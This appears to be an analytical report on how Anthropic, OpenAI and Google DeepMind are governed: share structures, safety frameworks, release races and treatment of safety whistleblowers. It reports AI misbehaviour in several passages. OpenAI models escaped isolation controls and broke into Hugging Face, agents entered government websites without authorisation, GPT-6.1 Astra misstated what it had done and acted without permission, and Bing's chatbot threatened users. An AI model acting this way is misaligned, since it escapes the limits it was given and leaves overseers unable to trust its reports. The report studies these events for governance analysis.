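Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 charter promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Either purpose is broad enough to justify releasing a model or holding it back. The legal form mainly protects directors who choose caution, by making it harder for investors to sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. It does little to make other directors cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, and not people harmed by an AI model, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, those shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

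Control of the company depends on who elects the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
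| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote now elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that investors holding preferred shares still controlled one of those seats and had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital to it. Anthropic raised $117 billion while taking away the only seat that outside investors could fill. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company by Zinner's figures, have no general vote.

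OpenAI had to loosen its structure in 2025 to get its funding, but Anthropic tightened its own and investors still bought the shares. The difference may be mostly timing, because demand for Anthropic's shares was huge. Axios had suggested in June that benefit-corporation status might lower the price, but the shares sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had estimated two days before they began trading. Investors have also become used to having little say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

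The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's substitute for a controlling nonprofit. Its five seats are for trustees who hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can notice that executives are breaking a promise without knowing how to train a model, but four people without that expertise may struggle to challenge a claim that a model is safe.

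The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, which gives it formal control, but its hold on the fourth seat is weak. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee must approve the trust's choice for one "designated" seat. If the committee refuses, the staff vote on the decision. The same process applies if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

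Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic is being reckless and want directors who will replace the chief executive. They can fill three seats freely. The founders fill three others, so the designated director has the deciding vote. If the founders and most of the staff support the current designated director, the trustees cannot remove that person without alleging misconduct. If the staff side with the trustees instead, the founders lose. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

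Anthropic's employees therefore have formal power over the board, which OpenAI's employees had informally in 2023. They could use it to make the company more cautious, and more people at Anthropic might do so than at most companies, Evan Hubinger among them. But many employees also own shares, and voting for a board that would slow the company down could make them poorer. Anthropic's special voting shares for staff carry no claim on profits, but the same people may still hold ordinary shares.

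Jay Kreps, who held the trust's fourth board seat, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by October. This left it with three of the six sitting directors. As loops notes, the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director without a conflict of interest. During those months, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's three directors with the support of the other two directors, although there is no sign that the board ever split that way.

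The trust's other powers are hard to judge. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can block important decisions but operates under undisclosed provisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can object. These accounts are consistent if the trust acts mainly by choosing directors and warning them in time.

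If most of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use their extra Class F votes, those votes follow the public's. Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower to take over the board.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind dealt with the cost of computing by selling itself to Google in 2014. The sale meant it no longer had to court investors, but it gave Google control of the company. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, such as the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main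 AI research group, and put the combined team to work on models for its products.

DeepMind's leaders knew what control they wanted, but they asked for it after giving up the power to insist on it. Google was paying for their staff and computers and had little reason to agree. Anthropic's founders wrote their terms while investors were still competing to fund the company, which gave them a much stronger bargaining position.

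Google's ownership has some advantages for safety. Google's advertising income lets DeepMind lose money on a model, or delay its release by a few months, and still cover its expenses. But DeepMind has no separate body that could defend such a delay if Google's executives wanted the model released.

### Who can stop a release

The three companies give the decision to release a model, and the power to replace whoever makes it, to different people:

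| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive or a designated alternative, and the foundation's safety committee | Executives, whom the board supervises | Google's executives |
| Who can remove the chief executive | The commercial board, whose directors the foundation can replace | The board, where the trust elects four directors and the founders three | Google for DeepMind's chief, and Alphabet's board for Google's |
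| Who has the last word on the directors | The foundation's board | The trust, the founders and, for one seat, the staff | Alphabet's shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding about half of the votes |

Of the three, OpenAI has the clearest outside veto. Its safety committee can stop a particular model without first having to appoint new directors to replace the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

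Oversight powers are hard to rely on when nobody has used them against a profitable product. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 in a dispute about trust rather than revenue, and had to take him back. There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's safety committee halting a release over the company's objections, or of Anthropic's trust replacing directors to slow the company down. Anthropic's most costly acts of restraint, such as refusing the Pentagon's terms, came from its executives. The overseers may never have needed to intervene, or they may have changed decisions in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Aprill makes the same complaint about AI companies generally, because the law requires them to disclose so little about their governance.

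Even trustees willing to use their powers would have to act in time. Appointing directors who then replace an executive could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trustees would also depend on the executives for most of what they knew about the model.

### What money and founder control do for caution

Revenue pays for safety research as well as for the next model. If Anthropic spent 5% of its third-quarter sales on safety, it would spend $840 million in three months, nearly as much as OpenAI's backers pledged in 2015 for all of its work. A nonprofit funded by donations could hardly match that, and it might have no frontier model to study. Whether this spending makes people safer overall depends on whether safety research advances faster than capabilities.

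Founder control could also protect cautious decisions. SAN warned in June that if OpenAI released a stronger model first, investors might attack Anthropic for being too slow, even if it had made the right decision. Under the final structure, they can complain and sell their shares, but they cannot vote out the founders' three directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to shield the leaders from this kind of pressure. The structure faced an early test at the end of November, less than two weeks after the listing, when Anthropic delayed its next model. If ordinary shareholders had elected the whole board, a chief executive might have been more hesitant to announce the delay to investors who had just paid $83 a share.

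The same voting control would also protect a founder who wanted to go faster. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and he has used his position to argue against the limits that Amodei wants. Founder control makes a company's caution depend on what a few people believe, and their beliefs may change as they get richer or fall behind competitors.

The founders' wealth also depends on the share price. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. When the price moves by one dollar, each founder gains or loses about $240 million. That is more than thirteen times Dario Amodei's 2025 pay from the company, which Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report, gives as nearly $18 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which weakens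 the personal motive, but someone who plans to fund good causes may want a high share price even more than someone who plans to spend the money on themselves.

The founders' 50.1% of the shareholders' vote also does not protect them from Anthropic's suppliers. Google's $10 billion purchase in November used up half of the money that Anthropic could still request from it, and the other half comes with conditions. Contracts set when Anthropic can draw on such financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Suppliers have little need to do so while Anthropic has cash. If a long pause used up the cash, the founders would have to bargain with the suppliers for more time.

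## Safety pledges and decisions to release or hold back

A founder with enough cash and votes to delay a model still has to decide which models to delay. The leading frontier AI companies have tried to settle this by publishing safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards needed for particular dangerous abilities. The frameworks are meant to set the rules before anyone knows how much money a particular model would make. But each company wrote its own framework, largely judges its own compliance, and can rewrite the rules.

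### From a dangerous ability to a release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a framework is meant to work:

1. **Name the ability.** OpenAI tracks a few abilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons.
2. **Set thresholds.** OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
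3. **Test the model.** On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.
4. **Add safeguards.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.
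5. **Decide.** A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating and less than four weeks after the first alarm. The company had spent those weeks tightening security, so the short gap does not prove that it neglected safety. But the timing shows how much depends on the fifth step, in which executives who want to sell the model also judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

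Testing is the other weak point, because showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

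OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind nuclear operators prepare, but OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

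### How the pledges changed

All three leading companies have revised their frameworks, and all three have made some promises depend on what rivals do:

| | First version | Later version | Where rivals come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities | July 2026: publish safety goals and risk reports, and delay in certain situations | Promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if its rivals are all demonstrably careful |
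| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing still rated High after safeguards, and stop developing anything still rated Critical | April 2025: release High models with sufficient safeguards, and protect Critical ones during development | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: test for "critical capability levels" and prepare safeguards for them | September 2025: also cover harmful manipulation and models that resist human control | Said in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

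Before relaxing a requirement under its clause about rivals, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks. OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation persuasively.

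There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a rival has released a model that will help anybody make a dangerous virus, a strict filter on OpenAI's model protects fewer people, because a would-be attacker can use the rival's model instead, and it still annoys honest biologists. But the filter still matters if OpenAI's model is better than the rival's or has far more users. The clause also lets the least careful company lower the standard for a more careful one.

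Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment in its original policy. That policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Its stated reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

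Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
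- **Everyone else is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches them.

The list omits the situation that Anthropic's leaders describe most often, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Even the two promises depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models that Anthropic will rarely have.

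The second promise could still help to create the mutual trust that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to keep to a safe pace, though it would help much more if the rivals made the same promise. OpenAI's clause permits it to be less careful when others are careless, but does not commit it to being careful when others are.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new policy at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and thinks aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust, since some people had supported or joined the company partly because of its promises. Both have a point. A company that knows it will not keep a promise should say so, and Anthropic did this before the promise came due, since it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which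 careful firms stop and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". But a promise to pause is mainly useful for holding a company to its word when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because of that possible expense.

Smaller revisions to safety pledges can matter as much as larger ones. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed that level. Anthropic said the main danger at that stage came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions. That is plausible, but the change also made the security requirement easier to meet just before it applied.

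In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools are speeding up research enormously but other factors are keeping overall progress steady. The group's statement to ABC News in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before did not show that the company had crossed the threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic itself compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and decides whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

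Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning before the company drops a promise.

### When to launch

Safety frameworks specify what a company must do before a launch, but competition affects how long it is willing to spend doing it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release a product that may be unsafe. It finds that competing firms can release too early because being first is valuable, or too late because each wants to learn from the other's experience.

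An invented example shows how the first problem arises. Two firms have built similar models for a market worth 100, with a 30% chance that both models share a dangerous fault. A firm that launches a faulty model loses 50. A year of testing would reveal the fault in time, but if both firms waited, a tenth of the market's value would be gone. A firm that launches a year before its rival takes 80 of the 100, and firms that launch together split the market. Each firm can then expect to gain:

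| | If the rival launches now | If the rival tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20 | 41 |
| Test for a year | 14 | 31.5 |

Each firm expects to earn more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and expect 20 each, although they could expect 31.5 each if both tested.

Choi and colleagues find that this race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. One reason may be that similar models share faults. If each model in the example instead had an independent 30% chance of a fault, a firm that waited might see its rival's model fail and have the market to itself. The advantage of launching ahead of a rival that is still testing would then fall from 9.5 to about 4. Frontier AI companies use similar methods, chips and data, so their models may well share faults.

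The second problem arises if only real use can reveal the fault and customers switch so easily that the first firm keeps a share of the market worth just 55. Releasing first is then worth 23.5, compared with 31.5 for following. Each firm would rather the other released first, so customers may wait a long time for a product worth having.

Choi and colleagues compare both outcomes with what the firms would do if they maximised their combined profit. Even when that would lead them to launch at the best time for society, competition can make them launch too soon. A company can therefore be telling the truth when it says it would test for longer if its rivals did.

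### Cases of haste

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google executives told staff that mistakes would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google then changed course and announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

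Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within ten days the chatbot had threatened some users and told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft against rushing. The chatbot was too weak to do serious damage, but the case is good evidence of haste because the motive, the warning and the failure are all documented.

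The evidence about OpenAI's own testing comes mostly from unnamed employees:

- **GPT-4o, May 2024.** The Washington Post reported that OpenAI gave its safety testers about a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its staff.
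- **o3, April 2025.** The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine this reasoning model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised framework appeared shortly after the reports of shorter tests. Testing may have become shorter partly because the company was relying more on automated tests, which can do in hours what used to take people weeks. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought of. If the tester's recollection is right, a one-week test would have missed some of GPT-4's most worrying abilities.

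Google had promised governments that it would report on the safety of important new models, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it didn't publish the accompanying safety document until about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, although the public could already use the model.

More recently, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Until it is clear which account is right, the newspaper's report is weak evidence about how carefully the company tests its models.

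### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's largest known halt to its own research came after its models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The company was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

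OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed them to resume one type at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the largest planned run was still on hold while the company did smaller ones to learn how the model behaved. If an automated monitor now reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

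The company says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic, whose accounts are public, takes in $15 million in about two hours. Monitoring is more expensive, because it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. That makes monitoring about a sixth of the new total, and a smaller share of a whole computing cluster, since not all computing needs monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates the share as a fifth of a cluster.

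The delay probably did only modest harm to OpenAI's competitive position too. If OpenAI were one of the three evenly matched firms in Gan's worked example, delaying everything by two weeks would reduce its chance of winning the race from 33.3% to 32.5%. OpenAI delayed only part of its work, and it still released Astra 16 days after the August statement.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to act. Its own systems had been vulnerable, another break-in could have brought lawsuits, and customers do not want an agent that attacks strangers. But holding back its largest run until there was better evidence of alignment went further than fixing a security hole required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 2 September,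 however, Anthropic had disclosed a temporary pause of its own. At least in public, Anthropic had not responded to OpenAI's restraint by speeding up.

Despite the repairs, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

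### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

A week later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers objected after testing it. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff reports that OpenAI dropped the release and turned to making later models safer, though some outlets called this a delay.

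OpenAI lost the October launch and at least some of what it had spent on the model. The loss was easier to bear because the company had plenty of other new products. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

Both faults would also have made GPT-6.1 a poor product, since few businesses want an assistant that lies about its work. The announcement was well timed, too, coming the day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting where AI executives were to face questions about safety. But a company that cared only about publicity could have released the model and called it experimental. OpenAI's testers had to fit their work around a launch date in 2024, according to the Washington Post's sources, so the fact that their objections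 stopped a launch in 2026 is evidence that the company had become more careful.

Anthropic's main case of restraint came in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

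Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales by restricting the model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It could still sell its older models in the meantime, and the restriction brought it attention, goodwill from the organisations it helped, and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. These benefits do not make the decision insincere. The restriction also gave defenders a head start, which benefited the public whatever Anthropic's motives were.

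Some limits on releases have come from requests outside the company. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI limited its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the US government had cleared, after a request from the Trump administration in June 2026. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done on its own.

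In each of these cases, the company had something else to sell while it waited. The cases show that frontier AI companies will accept a delay of weeks or a couple of months, even close to a planned launch. They provide little evidence of how a company would act if it had no other competitive product and a rival was about to overtake it, a situation Anthropic's revised policy leaves open.

### How well companies keep their promises

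In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies covering areas such as outside testing, security and public reporting, and 16 companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) broke the eight commitments into specific actions and gave a company points for each action it had publicly shown it was taking. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

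A score of zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so publicly. Such silence is easiest to excuse for security, because describing security measures may help attackers. But rivals have little reason to match a promise if they cannot check whether it was kept.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades depend on the experts'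 judgement, so they are better for comparing companies than for measuring how safe any of them is. The grades also predate Anthropic's revised policy and the break-ins of 2026.

Some safety pledges are specific enough to check directly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune cited several people familiar with it who said the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

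After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second lapse is more serious, because a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability can make a model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in every case. It also allowed itself six months between rounds of testing instead of three, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

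## What happens to employees who warn

When a company judges its own compliance with its safety framework, its employees may be the only people who can tell when it is wrong. They work with new models before the public does, but most of them cannot stop a release and have to convince someone who can.

### From the researcher to the person who decides

Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model behaves well only when it can tell that somebody is testing it. Her warning could fail at several points:

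1. She may keep quiet, because she would lose valuable shares if the company dismissed her.
2. Her manager may not pass the warning on, particularly if the company judges managers by whether they launch on time.
3. The executives may hear the warning and launch anyway.
4. The directors, who could overrule the executives, may never hear it.
5. If she then considers telling a regulator or a newspaper, her confidentiality agreement may forbid it and the law may not protect her.

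If she gives up and resigns, the next warning has to come from colleagues who may be less worried than she was.

There is little direct evidence about the second point because AI companies don't publish how they reward managers. The closest evidence is testimony from Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Leike joined Anthropic soon afterwards, so he had some reason to criticise a competitor, but the reported shortfall in computing power supports his complaint.

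Companies sometimes heed employees' warnings, as they did with the researchers' objections to GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is harder when customers would never notice the danger.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying for a set time. Anyone who leaves early loses their unvested shares. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had also been threatening to take back vested shares, which its employees had already earned.

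*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. The agreement would have stopped him from calling OpenAI careless even if he relied entirely on public information, whereas a confidentiality agreement only stops a former employee from revealing secrets.

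After press coverage, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. But the threat could still keep people quiet, because employees who had to decide whether to sign couldn't know if OpenAI would carry it out.

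In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

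Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is fair, but the lack of detail is hard to interpret, because confidentiality agreements might have kept the signers from saying more, or they might have had nothing specific to tell.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months at the company. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that employees' shares start to vest after six months, so he gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticized both companies in the post announcing his departure, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The post had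 more than 115 million views by the following day.

Giving up the shares makes Coxon's sincerity hard to doubt, but he did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

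Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours that AI could kill everyone, and kept his job. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic researchers echoed the concern. But Hubinger agreed with Coxon less than the headlines suggested. He was equally frank about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best, and this disagreement about the company's conduct is probably why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

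### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed safety staff Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing".

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts that week give these accounts:

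- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
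- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's reasoning and spot bad intentions. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI denies this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but it didn't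 specify them or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The public evidence can't settle who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details, which could be sensitive or invite a lawsuit. The researchers have an interest in their own version, although it includes some facts that are awkward for them, such as the email that Wang opened. They deny leaking a story about less monitorable models that The Information published on 1 September. Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. The letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which OpenAI was still writing its policies, so Korbak may have followed the company's customs and still have broken a rule.

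The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right. If a researcher at OpenAI can't tell what the three did wrong, she can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get her fired, so it is safest to have fewer of them. The three say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though nobody independent has measured this. OpenAI could reduce the fear by setting out clearly, as the three ask, how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and even strict rules would do less harm than unclear ones.

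### Leaving or staying

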